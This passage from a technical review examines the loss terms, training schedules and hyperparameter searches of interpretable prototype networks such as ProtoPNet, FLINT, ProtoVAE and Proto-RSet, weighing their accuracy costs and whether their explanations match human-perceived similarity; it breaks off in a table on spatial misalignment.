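The later terms are probably unhelpful at the start of training because the attribute scores are still close to random. The per-input entropy term would strengthen whichever attribute happened to score highest, and the agreement term would push the predictor to match a still untrained interpreter.

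To see how much timing matters, they varied the epoch at which the agreement term enters in a 25-epoch run on CIFAR-10. The conciseness and diversity terms always entered one epoch later.

| Epoch at which agreement enters | Accuracy of predictor | Agreement | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.6% | 93.5% | 0.421 |
| 8 | 84.5% | 93.7% | 0.432 |
| 14 | 84.2% | 92.1% | 0.445 |
| 21 | 84.6% | 91.2% | 0.450 |
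| 24 | 84.4% | 86.3% | 0.524 |

Starts between epochs 3 and 10 gave nearly the same results. With a start at epoch 24, the agreement term was active for only two epochs and the conciseness terms for only one. Agreement still reached 86.3%, which suggests that an interpreter learns to copy the predictor's classes quickly when it shares most of the predictor's layers. Reconstruction got worse even though its term was active throughout, presumably because the late terms changed the attributes and the decoder had little time to adapt. Accuracy did not reflect these differences, so a designer who monitors only accuracy would not notice a bad schedule.

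ProtoPNet is also trained in stages. In the version that Willard and colleagues use, the network first warms up with the pretrained encoder frozen, then trains the encoder and prototypes together, and then projects the prototypes for the first time. Ten rounds of last-layer training, joint training and projection follow. The L1 penalty matters only while the linear layer trains alone, so a designer can retune its weight afterwards without retraining the encoder. Changing the cluster or separation weight does require retraining the encoder, because those terms shape the latent space.

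Training can also be staged to give the prototypes a good starting position. *PTARL* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses prototypes to improve predictions from tables of data. It first trains an ordinary network on the task alone, runs k-means on the network's features, and uses the cluster centres as the initial prototypes. It then resets the network and retrains it with a term that draws each row's features towards a weighted mixture of prototypes, a term that keeps rows with different labels apart, and an orthogonality penalty on the prototypes. According to Ye and colleagues, training converges faster from this start than from random prototypes. The orthogonality penalty should also be needed less, because k-means rarely returns duplicate centres.

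### How much the weights matter

Xie and colleagues found that accuracy clearly depends on the weights. They trained proto-lm on film reviews with 11 classification weights from 0 to 1 and split the remainder equally between cohesion and separation. Accuracy was highest at a classification weight of 0.3 and declined above it. As the weight rose, the prototypes closest to an example review also fit it less well. At a weight of 0, the prototypes did not help with classification. The best classification weights for seven language tasks, including this one, were between 0.1 and 0.3.

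That range covers a nearly fourfold change in the relative weight of the other two terms. The three weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and only the ratios between them matter. Dividing each weight by the classification weight makes them comparable to ProtoPNet's. The other two terms then each have a relative weight of 1.2 when the classification weight is 0.3, and 4.5 when it is 0.1.

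Xie and colleagues also report that training converges to a lower loss with equal weights on cohesion and separation than with unequal ones. This is weak evidence for equal weights, and comparing accuracy would have been fairer, because changing the weights changes the loss function. Separation enters with a minus sign, so a larger weight on it can lower the total loss without improving the model.

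The number $K$ in the cohesion term works much like another weight. At $K=1$, each text pulls only the farthest prototype of its class, and the share of prototypes that project to a unique training text was highest. Larger values of $K$ pull many prototypes towards the same text, which produced more duplicates and slightly higher accuracy.

The diversity weight seemed to matter little for ProtoVerse. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues compared three values in five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks and tests each on a different fifth of the data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the five networks. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the network detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The first row is a ProtoPNet, which has no diversity term.

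| Diversity weight | Accuracy, averaged over classes | F1, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ProtoPNet) | 72.7 ± 4.5% | 67.3 ± 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 75.7 ± 3.9% | 69.5 ± 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 76.4 ± 6.0% | 76.0 ± 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.1 ± 2.1% | 72.0 ± 4.6% |

The study is too small to show which of the three weights gives the best accuracy. The training data contain only 38 severe fractures, or about eight per fold. Within a fold, classifying one of them differently changes the accuracy for that class by 13 percentage points and the average over the three classes by more than four, while accuracy differs by at most 1.3 points between the weights. A weight of 0.3 has a clearer advantage in the F1 scores. Including the term seems to matter at least as much as its exact weight.

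Jain, Arora and colleagues varied the weights of three loss terms (alignment with the data, diversity and sparsity) from 0.0001 to 1. As each weight increased, their network's gain in accuracy rose and then fell. Training was generally stable with weights of 0.1 or less.

A single curve could produce all of these results, even though they look contradictory. Accuracy would rise with a weight, stay nearly level over a wide middle range and then fall. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues vary their weight by a factor of five and could easily remain on the level part. Jain, Arora and colleagues cover a factor of 10,000 and find both the rise and the fall, and Xie and colleagues go as far as removing the classification term from the loss. FLINT's L1 strength fits the same pattern, with agreement steady from 1 to 3 and much lower at 5.

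The studies also vary only one weight or ratio at a time, so they can miss interactions between them. For example, a strong diversity term might be harmful with a weak cluster term but useful with a strong one. The studies also judge the weights mainly by accuracy, which can stay high while prototypes collapse, as OPAL's results on the pet datasets showed. Changing a weight may therefore alter the prototypes substantially even when accuracy stays level.

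### Bayesian search in ProtoPNeXt

Grid search, which tries every combination of a few values, quickly requires too much computation. Jain, Arora and colleagues consider six values for each of two prototype counts and five for each of three weights, which makes 4,500 combinations. They use Bayesian search instead, as do Willard and colleagues in ProtoPNeXt, a software framework for building and comparing prototype networks.

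A Bayesian search fits a cheap statistical model to the results of all runs so far. The model predicts how well untried settings will perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The search then trains a network with settings that look promising or that would reduce the uncertainty, adds the result to its data and repeats. Willard and colleagues start from these ranges and prior distributions:

| Setting | Prior |
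|---|---|
| Size of cluster weight | Normal, mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Size of separation weight | Normal, mean 0.08, standard deviation 0.1 |
| L1 weight | From 0.00001 to 0.001, each factor of ten equally likely |
| Prototypes per class | 1 to 16 |
| Latent dimension | From 1/16 to twice the encoder's number of channels |
| Extra layers after the encoder | 0 to 2 |
| Multiplier for learning rates | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.4 |
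| Epochs of warm-up, and of joint training before projection | 3 to 15 each |

The priors for the cluster and separation weights centre on ProtoPNet's usual values. The separation prior is so wide that about 21% of a normal distribution with these parameters lies below zero, where the term would pull images towards prototypes of other classes. The search can learn to avoid such values, but only by using runs to test them.

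Willard and colleagues wanted to know whether newer prototype networks are more accurate because of their design or because they were tuned more carefully, so they gave every design the same budget of 12 GPU-days per encoder. They compared ProtoPNet using ordinary distance, ProtoPNet using cosine similarity, and a version using cosine similarity and deformable prototypes, whose parts can shift relative to one another. They set aside a tenth of the bird training photographs to choose the settings.

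Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than ordinary distance with all six encoders. Even the first settings the search tried with cosine similarity were more accurate than the best it found with ordinary distance. With cosine similarity, the original ProtoPNet design also stopped improving after less than 100 of the 288 GPU-hours. The choice of similarity measure therefore affected accuracy more than anything the search could adjust.

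One likely reason is that a squared distance adds up over all coordinates, so it tends to grow with the latent dimension, which the search varied by a factor of up to 32. The same cluster weight can then be far too strong in one network and too weak in another. Cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1 in any dimension, so a weight that works for one network is more likely to work for another.

With the ResNet-50 encoder, the network with the highest validation accuracy classified 86.4% of the test photographs correctly. Willard and colleagues list 81.1% for the original ProtoPNet. Deformable prototypes reached 85.5% on the same budget, perhaps because they have more settings to tune.

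Willard and colleagues also report 87.0%, the accuracy they would have obtained by choosing the network by its test accuracy instead, because other papers in the field do not set aside validation data. The weights and accuracies published in those papers are therefore likely to make their methods look somewhat better than they are.

### Searching for accuracy and prototype quality together

A search for accuracy alone does not favor good prototypes, so in a further set of runs Willard and colleagues searched for networks that do well on both accuracy and a prototype score, the average of three measures between 0 and 1.

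Sparsity is high when the network has few distinct prototypes. For $P$ prototypes, $K$ classes, a latent grid of $H\times W$ patches and prototypes that each cover $h\times w$ patches, it is

$$v_{\text{sparse}}=\frac{K+\dfrac{K}{HW}}{P+\dfrac{P\,hw}{HW}}$$

For prototypes that cover one patch, this reduces to $K/P$. One prototype per class gives a sparsity of 1, two give 0.5, and ProtoPNet's usual ten give 0.1. Making prototypes larger lowers sparsity much less than adding more of them. One prototype per class that covers 3 × 3 patches of a 7 × 7 grid gives a sparsity of 0.86.

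Consistency measures how often a prototype activates on the same part of the object in different images. Stability measures how little a prototype's activation changes when random noise is added to the image. Neither measures whether people find high-scoring prototypes easier to understand.

The search maximises the product of accuracy and prototype score:

$$v_{\text{acc}}\cdot\frac{v_{\text{sparse}}+v_{\text{consist}}+v_{\text{stab}}}{3}$$

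The product of accuracy and the score gives equal weight to relative changes in each. For a network with an accuracy of 86.4% and a score of 67.6 out of 100, losing one percentage point of accuracy still increases the product if the score rises by more than about 0.8 points.

Willard and colleagues compared the two searches for three encoders, with ordinary and with deformable prototypes. When they picked the network with the best validation accuracy from each search, the joint search changed test accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 percentage points and raised the prototype score by 2.8 to 15.9 points. The score can rise with little change in accuracy because many networks have similar accuracy but very different prototype scores (statisticians call a set of models with similar accuracy a Rashomon set).

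The results for ResNet-50 also show how much depends on the final choice. Each cell gives test accuracy and prototype score.

| Prototypes | Network chosen by validation | Search for accuracy | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 86.4%, 67.6 | 86.2%, 81.4 |
| Ordinary | Joint objective | 82.2%, 80.9 | 83.8%, 85.9 |
| Deformable | Accuracy | 85.5%, 39.6 | 84.8%, 49.6 |
| Deformable | Joint objective | 81.4%, 60.4 | 79.8%, 56.6 |

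In the first row, the joint search lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and raises the score by 13.8. The drop in accuracy is this small partly because Willard and colleagues picked the most accurate network that the joint search had found. The network that does best on the joint objective is 2.4 points less accurate than that one. In the last row, the joint search did worse on both measures than the search for accuracy, so a limited search does not reliably find the best network even on the objective it optimizes.

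The search behind the first row also varied the number of prototypes, which enters the sparsity measure directly, so the gain does not come from the loss weights alone. Willard and colleagues display 253 prototypes that appear to come from the jointly tuned network. That is about 1.3 per class, which gives a sparsity of 0.79. If the network from the accuracy search had 2.7 prototypes per class, the difference in sparsity would account for the whole 13.8-point gain, even if consistency and stability had not changed. Willard and colleagues describe the tuned networks as better on all three measures, and their example images do show more consistent prototypes, but their tables give only the combined score. A search that fixed the number of prototypes and varied only the weights would show what the weights contribute.

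They weight the three measures equally because they did not know in advance what values were achievable, and they do not claim that this mix is ideal. A designer can avoid fixing the mix in advance by keeping every network that no other network beats on both accuracy and score, an approach called Pareto search. Among the four ResNet-50 networks with ordinary prototypes, this rules out only the one with 82.2% accuracy and a score of 80.9. The choice among the other three depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable for the application.

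Comparing finished networks in this way can also reveal compromises that no loss weight would select. Suppose training could produce three networks:

| Network | Classification loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the total loss is $\lambda$ for A, $0.6+0.6\lambda$ for B and 1 for C. A has the lowest total when $\lambda$ is below 1, and C does when $\lambda$ is above 1. B never has the lowest total, although it may be the most useful of the three. A designer can get B by instead minimizing the classification loss while limiting the penalty to at most 0.7.

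## What the interpretability terms cost in accuracy and fidelity

A designer who picks network B over network A accepts a higher classification loss in return for a lower penalty. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is necessary in real networks.

### Two views of the trade-off

One view is that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* says that building truly interpretable models as accurate as black boxes is an unresolved challenge, and that non-interpretable models usually do better on image tasks. Gautam and colleagues criticise several earlier self-explaining networks, including ProtoPNet and FLINT, for sacrificing accuracy. Parekh and colleagues split FLINT into a predictor and an interpreter partly to avoid this trade-off.

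Cynthia Rudin, who co-authored the papers on ProtoPNet and its whole-image predecessor, is the best-known defender of the view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. In the paper on the predecessor, Li and colleagues argue that a task may have many models of almost equal accuracy, and that the extra loss terms can select an interpretable one.

Each view has a simple formal core. Let $C(w)$ be the training classification loss of a network with parameters $w$, and let $R(w)$ be a penalty that is never negative. Let $w^*$ minimise $C$ alone and $w_\lambda$ minimise $C+\lambda R$. Then

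$$C(w_\lambda)\ \ge\ C(w^*)$$

because no network has a lower classification loss than $w^*$. Adding a term therefore cannot lower the best attainable training classification loss.

For the second view, suppose that some other network $w'$ has a classification loss at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. Since $w_\lambda$ minimises the total,

$$C(w_\lambda)+\lambda R(w_\lambda)\ \le\ C(w')+\lambda R(w')\ \le\ C(w^*)+\epsilon+\lambda R(w')$$

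and dropping the non-negative term on the left gives

$$C(w_\lambda)-C(w^*)\ \le\ \epsilon+\lambda R(w')$$

If $w'$ has a penalty of zero, adding the penalty to the objective raises the unpenalized loss by at most $\epsilon$, however large the penalty's weight. A large Rashomon set (the networks whose unpenalized loss is close to the minimum) is more likely to contain such a $w'$, but does not guarantee one, because every network in the set could have a nonzero penalty.

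Neither inequality determines test accuracy. Cross-entropy can rise without changing any prediction, for example when the probability of the true class falls from 0.99 to 0.90. A penalty can also stop the network from fitting peculiarities of the training images, which may raise test accuracy. Gradient descent rarely reaches the true minimum, so adding a term can raise cross-entropy by more than the second inequality allows, or help training find a better solution.

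### Networks with and without the interpretable parts

Li and colleagues compared their digit network with two others, training all three for 1,500 epochs on randomly distorted images. The first replaced the 15 prototypes with an ordinary layer of 15 outputs, and the second also lacked the decoder. Test accuracy was 99.22% for the prototype network, 99.24% for the first alternative and 99.23% for the second. On 10,000 test images, the prototype network therefore made two more errors than the first alternative and one more than the second.

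On the car pictures, the prototype network reached 93.5% test accuracy and the plain network 94.2%, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154. On the 1,859 training pictures, the accuracies were 98.2% and 99.8%, a difference of about 30 pictures. The prototype network thus fitted the training data less closely but did almost as well on new data. This agrees with Li and colleagues' remark that their two distance terms seem to reduce overfitting.

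Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on a harder task, telling bird species apart. They used six encoders and compared each version with a plain classifier that had the same encoder and the same cropped photographs.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Plain classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
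| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was on average 0.8 points less accurate than the plain classifiers. Each accuracy is the mean of three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains and losses. ProtoPNet gained accuracy only with the two encoders whose plain classifiers were the least accurate, perhaps because those classifiers had more to gain from regularisation.

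Chen and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets, which raised accuracy to 84.8%. The combined network has 30 prototypes per class instead of ten, so its explanations are longer. Chen and colleagues compare it with other published networks, but a comparison with three plain classifiers combined in the same way would be fairer.

These experiments remove the prototype layer along with the loss terms, so they can't show which of the two caused a difference. Parekh and colleagues tested the loss terms more directly by training the same predictor with FLINT's extra terms and with the classification loss alone. The last column of the table gives the interpreter's accuracy when it acts as the classifier.

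| Dataset | Predictor, classification loss only | Predictor, all FLINT terms | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% |

The terms changed the predictor's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In single runs on harder data, accuracy went from 70.7% to 70.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and from 71.3% to 71.0% on the bird dataset.

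This is good evidence that the terms did not harm the predictor, but it is a weak test of the first view, because FLINT doesn't require the predictor to classify through a small set of attributes, and the predictor's last layers remain those of an ordinary black box.

### The accuracy of FLINT's interpreter

The interpreter has to classify through a few attributes. It is 3.7 points less accurate than the predictor on FashionMNIST, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points less accurate on the other three datasets. On FashionMNIST, then, part of the accuracy loss has moved from the predictor to the interpreter. Using the interpreter as the classifier, which Parekh and colleagues suggest for complete faithfulness, would bring that loss back.

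FLINT's classification loss applies only to the predictor, so the interpreter learns the classes mainly by copying the predictor's outputs. Training the interpreter directly on the true labels might close some of the accuracy gap.

The size of the gap also depends on the encoder. Gautam and colleagues retrained FLINT and ProtoPNet with ProtoVAE's encoder and compared them with a black-box model that used the same encoder. Their FLINT figures are for its interpreter.

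| Dataset | Black box | FLINT's interpreter | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.5% | 91.5% | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% | 84.6% |
| QuickDraw | 86.7% | 82.6% | 58.7% | 87.5% |
| House numbers | 92.3% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 92.2% |

With this encoder, FLINT's interpreter matches the black box on FashionMNIST but is more than four points behind on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw. Parekh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so neither set of results shows how much FLINT's terms reduce performance in general.

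ProtoVAE is at least as accurate as the black box on four datasets and 0.1 points behind on the fifth. Gautam and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the regularising effect of the variational autoencoder and to having several prototypes per class. In their MNIST ablation, removing the orthogonality and divergence terms lowered accuracy by half a point, which supports the first explanation. ProtoVAE's lead on QuickDraw is less certain, because they trained the black box for four epochs and ProtoVAE for ten.

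ProtoPNet does far worse here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, trailing the black box by 28 points on QuickDraw. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to projection, arguing that few training images represent a class well enough to serve as prototypes. Collapse may be as important, since all ten of ProtoPNet's "lion" prototypes came from just two training images, one of them uninformative. Some of the gap may also reflect a lack of tuning, because Gautam and colleagues took ProtoPNet's learning rates and loss weights from the original paper, which used photographs of birds and cars.

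### Separating the terms from architecture and tuning

One way to see how much these other choices matter is to hold the loss terms fixed and vary everything else. Li, Rudolf and colleagues, in *HyperPG*, do this with ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms at their usual weights. They compare prototypes based on distance and on cosine similarity with two other kinds:

- **Gaussian:** a normal distribution in the latent space, whose density at a patch is the similarity.
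- **HyperPG:** a direction plus a preferred cosine similarity to that direction and a spread around it. If the preferred value is 0.5, the prototype responds most to patches at 60 degrees from its direction, which form a ring on the sphere.

They also compare two training schemes. The full scheme is ProtoPNet's, with separate stages, warm-up and learning-rate schedules. The simplified scheme uses one optimiser and a constant learning rate throughout. The table shows accuracy on the bird photographs. ViT is a vision transformer, an encoder that uses attention instead of convolution.

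| Prototype | ResNet-50, full | DenseNet-121, full | ResNet-50, simplified | DenseNet-121, simplified | ViT, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain classifier) | 79.2% | 75.5% | 79.2% | 75.5% | 78.5% |
| Distance | 73.9% | 76.4% | 61.4% | 57.8% | 23.4% |
| Cosine | 78.5% | 80.4% | 71.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Gaussian | 6.4% | 75.7% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 4.2% |
| HyperPG | 77.8% | 78.7% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 72.9% |

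With ResNet-50, an interpretable network loses 0.7 points with cosine prototypes and full training, 5.3 with distance prototypes and full training, and 17.8 with distance prototypes and simplified training. The loss terms have the same formulas and weights in all three cases. Differences this large can easily hide the effect of the terms themselves.

Some of the difference between prototype types in the experiment may come from the loss weights, because the same weights can suit one similarity measure better than another. It is also unclear which parts of full training account for its higher accuracy, because the simplified scheme changes several at once.

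The plain classifier needs as much scrutiny as the prototype network. With DenseNet-121, cosine prototypes beat it by 4.9 points, but the plain network reached only 75.5% here, compared with 80.5% in Chen and colleagues' experiments on cropped photographs. A weak baseline can make the interpretability terms appear to improve accuracy, just as an untuned prototype network can make them appear to reduce it greatly. Willard and colleagues used the same tuning method on both sides when they searched for networks with both good accuracy and good prototypes. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points, which is better evidence that the terms can have little effect on it.

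Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test images. If a loss term keeps the prototypes on the bird, the network can no longer recognise gulls by the water behind them, so its accuracy may fall on ordinary test photographs even though its reasoning has improved. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* includes a suitable test, which evaluates ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on photographs of ten kinds of animal, sorted by colour so that the training and test images have different backgrounds. The paper's library contains 22 measures of the networks and their prototypes, 13 of them new, so users can compare accuracy with explanation quality on the same data.

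### Conflicts among FLINT's terms

Improving one interpretability property can damage another, even when the classifier stays accurate. On QuickDraw, FLINT's entropy terms lowered the agreement between interpreter and predictor by only 0.7 points, averaged over the four L1 strengths that Parekh and colleagues tried. Raising the L1 strength from 1 to 5 without the entropy terms lowered agreement much more, from 92.7% to 84.2%. At a strength of 5, the penalty has five times the weight of the agreement term in the total loss.

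Without the entropy terms, this loss of agreement is not mathematically necessary. Dividing every attribute score by ten and multiplying the interpreter's last-layer weights by ten would cut the L1 penalty by 90% without changing any prediction. The decoder could rescale its input in the same way. Training evidently did not take full advantage of this rescaling, perhaps because an attribute that L1 pushes to zero on every image no longer receives a gradient. The loss of agreement therefore seems to come at least partly from how the network trains rather than from a lack of good solutions. With the entropy terms, rescaling has less benefit because smaller scores have a higher softmax entropy.

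The number of attributes in the dictionary has a larger effect:

| Dataset | Attributes | Agreement | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 87.4% | 0.058 |
| MNIST | 8 | 97.5% | 0.053 |
| MNIST | 25 | 98.8% | 0.029 |
| QuickDraw | 4 | 19.5% | 0.094 |
| QuickDraw | 8 | 57.6% | 0.079 |
| QuickDraw | 24 | 90.8% | 0.069 |

Four attributes are nearly enough for one dataset and almost useless for the other, although both have ten classes. The conciseness terms may explain this difference. Suppose that only one attribute is active for each image. The score of class $k$ is then the attribute's score times its weight for that class, so the model predicts the class with the largest weight, however strong the attribute is. Four attributes can then produce only four different predictions. If the ten classes are equally common, this limits agreement to about 40%, or about 80% with eight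 attributes.

The QuickDraw results lie below these limits, but the MNIST results lie above them, so the interpreter must combine attributes on MNIST. The loss weights make this easier, because the L1 penalty's weight relative to the agreement term is a fifteenth of what it is on QuickDraw. When there are many classes, a designer can't have a tiny dictionary, one attribute per explanation and high agreement together.

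The choice of hidden layer creates another conflict. In Parekh and colleagues' comparison of layers on QuickDraw, moving from the thirteenth convolutional layer to the sixteenth raised agreement, shortened explanations and increased the predictor's own accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%, but it also increased reconstruction loss from 0.073 to 0.081. That increase in loss is nearly as large as the one from cutting the dictionary from 24 attributes to eight.

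### Proto-RSet: choosing among equally good last layers

If many models are about equally good, a designer could compute the set of good networks and let users choose an interpretable one from it, instead of adding a loss term and retraining. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Proto-RSet.

The full Rashomon set of a ProtoPNet is far too complicated to compute, so they train one network in the usual way, freeze its encoder and prototypes, and vary only the last layer. They also allow a prototype to count only towards its own class, which leaves one weight per prototype. Training these weights is a convex problem with a best solution $w^*$. Near it, the loss is approximately

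$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at $w^*$. There is no linear term because the slope is zero at the minimum. In most of their experiments, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues accept any last layer whose loss is at most 10% above the best. The acceptable weight vectors then form an ellipsoid around $w^*$.

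Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. The weight vectors with that weight at zero form a plane, and if the plane cuts the ellipsoid, their intersection is another ellipsoid, so the user can remove one prototype after another. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, Proto-RSet reports that removing the prototype would raise the loss too much.

In an invented example, two prototypes have optimal weights of 3 and 2, and the loss may rise by at most 0.05. Both respond to mostly the same photographs, so $H$ has 0.04 on its diagonal and 0.036 off it. Setting only the second weight to zero would raise the loss by ½ × 0.04 × 2² = 0.08, which exceeds the limit. If the first weight also rises from 3 to 4.8, the loss rises by only 0.015, so the second prototype can be removed. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, changing the first weight would not offset any of the 0.08 increase, and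 the second prototype could not be removed. In one of the real networks, removing a prototype for the least auklet, a small seabird, raised the weight of another prototype for that species from 5.0 to 9.0.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on birds, cars and dogs, with six encoders for each. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes once the initial network was ready. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes, one at a time, which took a few seconds at most per prototype. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all 18 cases. Deleting a prototype and fully re-optimising the other weights should preserve accuracy about as well, so Proto-RSet's main advantages are its speed and warnings.

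They also trained a ProtoPNet on deliberately flawed data. They added a square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and the network learned to use the squares. Then 31 people recruited online removed the prototypes that focused on squares, about 81 each on average. The table compares four ways to carry out these removals. ProtoPDebug retrains the network with a loss term that penalises the forbidden prototypes.

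| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |
| Set them to zero and retrain the last layer with an L1 penalty on them | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied widely, and some networks became far less accurate. Its loss term discourages forbidden prototypes but doesn't exclude them. For one participant's choices, 6.3% of the prototypes in ProtoPDebug's network still focused on squares, compared with 0.5% for Proto-RSet. The L1 penalty has the same weakness because removed prototypes can regain weight during retraining.

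These results support Rudin's view only in part. The initial networks were trained with cluster, separation and orthogonality terms, so any accuracy lost to those terms was lost before Proto-RSet began. The experiments show that a trained ProtoPNet has many possible last layers of similar quality, but they do not show that an encoder trained with the terms can be as accurate as one trained without them.

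How a constraint affects accuracy can depend on which prototypes are available. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types. Ten of its 21 distinct prototypes either lay outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet identified the tenth as necessary, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

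The warning protects accuracy, but it doesn't show that the prototype is medically sensible. A prototype that lies off the lesion may be useful only because the training and test photographs share some irrelevant cue. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues therefore added 25 random patches from the training images as candidate prototypes and recomputed the set. They could then remove all ten unwanted prototypes, along with nine of the new ones that showed mostly background, without changing the original accuracy. The final network had 27 prototypes, compared with 12 in the version that kept the tenth unwanted prototype.

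## Whether satisfying the terms makes explanations understandable

Users of Proto-RSet could remove the prototypes that focused on coloured squares because they could see what those prototypes showed. No loss term guarantees that people can see what a prototype shows. The cluster term measures distances between vectors, the conciseness terms measure how scores or weights are distributed, and the orthogonality penalties measure angles. A network can do well on all these terms even if people see no resemblance between a prototype and the image, or can't use the resemblance to judge a prediction.

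Supporters of prototypes argue that people already reason by similarity. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which concerns explanations for tabular data, gives the example of doctors, who compare patients with mental prototypes called illness scripts. *This looks like what?* (2025) objects that networks with part prototypes are not interpretable in practice, because they learn the parts without guidance about what these should mean to people. Both can be right, since comparison with examples may suit people and still fail when the network measures similarity differently from how they judge it.

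### Similarity that people do not see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe a semantic gap between the similarity a network computes and the similarity people see. They tested ProtoPNet for patches that it scores as similar but people see as different, and for the reverse.

For the first test, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it well, such as a bird's head. They then searched for a change too small for people to see, at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that would move the best match elsewhere, for example to the bird's stomach. The search succeeded for at least one of the five closest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with the ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with ResNet-34.

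Training on images with similar noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0% but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. This kind of noise rarely occurs unless someone crafts it, so the second test matters more for ordinary use.

In that test, Hoffmann and colleagues saved all training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The ResNet-18 network classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when the same species were compressed, and 44.8% when none were. Only the photographs of those 100 species differed between the two test sets, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about 71 percentage points. Similarity scores also dropped sharply in the examples they show, although the two versions of each photograph look alike.

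ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms were active during this training, and they probably made the problem worse. Every photograph of a compressed species has the same artefacts, while photographs of half of the other species have none. Encoding the artefacts therefore brings images closer to their own species' prototypes and moves them away from those of many other species. The explanation still shows only a patch of a bird, so a user can't tell that compression affected the result.

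Compressing a random half of all training images mostly solved the problem, with accuracies of 74.7% and 76.3% on the two test sets. But designers can only apply this fix to irrelevant cues they already know about.

### Heat maps that mark the wrong region

Each cell in ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 similarity maps can depend on much of the image, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before. ProtoPNet enlarges these maps to make its heat maps, so a viewer may wrongly infer that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

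Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, show how this can hide a flaw. They put a yellow square on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. ProtoPNet then recognised all test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. None of the heat maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, though two seemed to include part of it. Removing those two prototypes lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which looked like a success. But retraining the last layer raised accuracy back to 88.8%, so the remaining prototypes must have encoded the square too.

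Gautam and colleagues propose a more precise heat map, which needs no new loss term. Their method assigns a prototype's similarity score to the best-matching grid cell, then passes the score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among neurons according to how much each contributed. For a network trained with the square on half of the stop signs, these maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square. Deleting the bad prototypes would have left none, so Gautam and colleagues recommend removing the flawed images from the training data instead.

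Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, try to prevent the problem during training. They measure it in three steps:

1. Find the prototype that best matches a test photograph, and draw a box around the top 10% of its heat map.
2. Change the pixels outside the box, within a set limit, to lower the prototype's similarity score as much as possible.
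3. Compare the new heat map and score with the old ones.

If the box showed what the prototype responds to, the score would stay the same. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

Their loss term requires two passes through the network. The first gives the similarity map $s$ of a randomly chosen prototype of the image's class. They then set all pixels outside the top 10% of that map to zero and compute a second map, $\bar s$. The loss is the difference between the two:

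$$\mathcal L_{align}=\|s-\bar s\|_2$$

They also tried covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. In the table, "box shift" is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes.

| Training of ProtoPNet | Birds: box shift | Birds: fall in score | Cars: box shift | Cars: fall in score |
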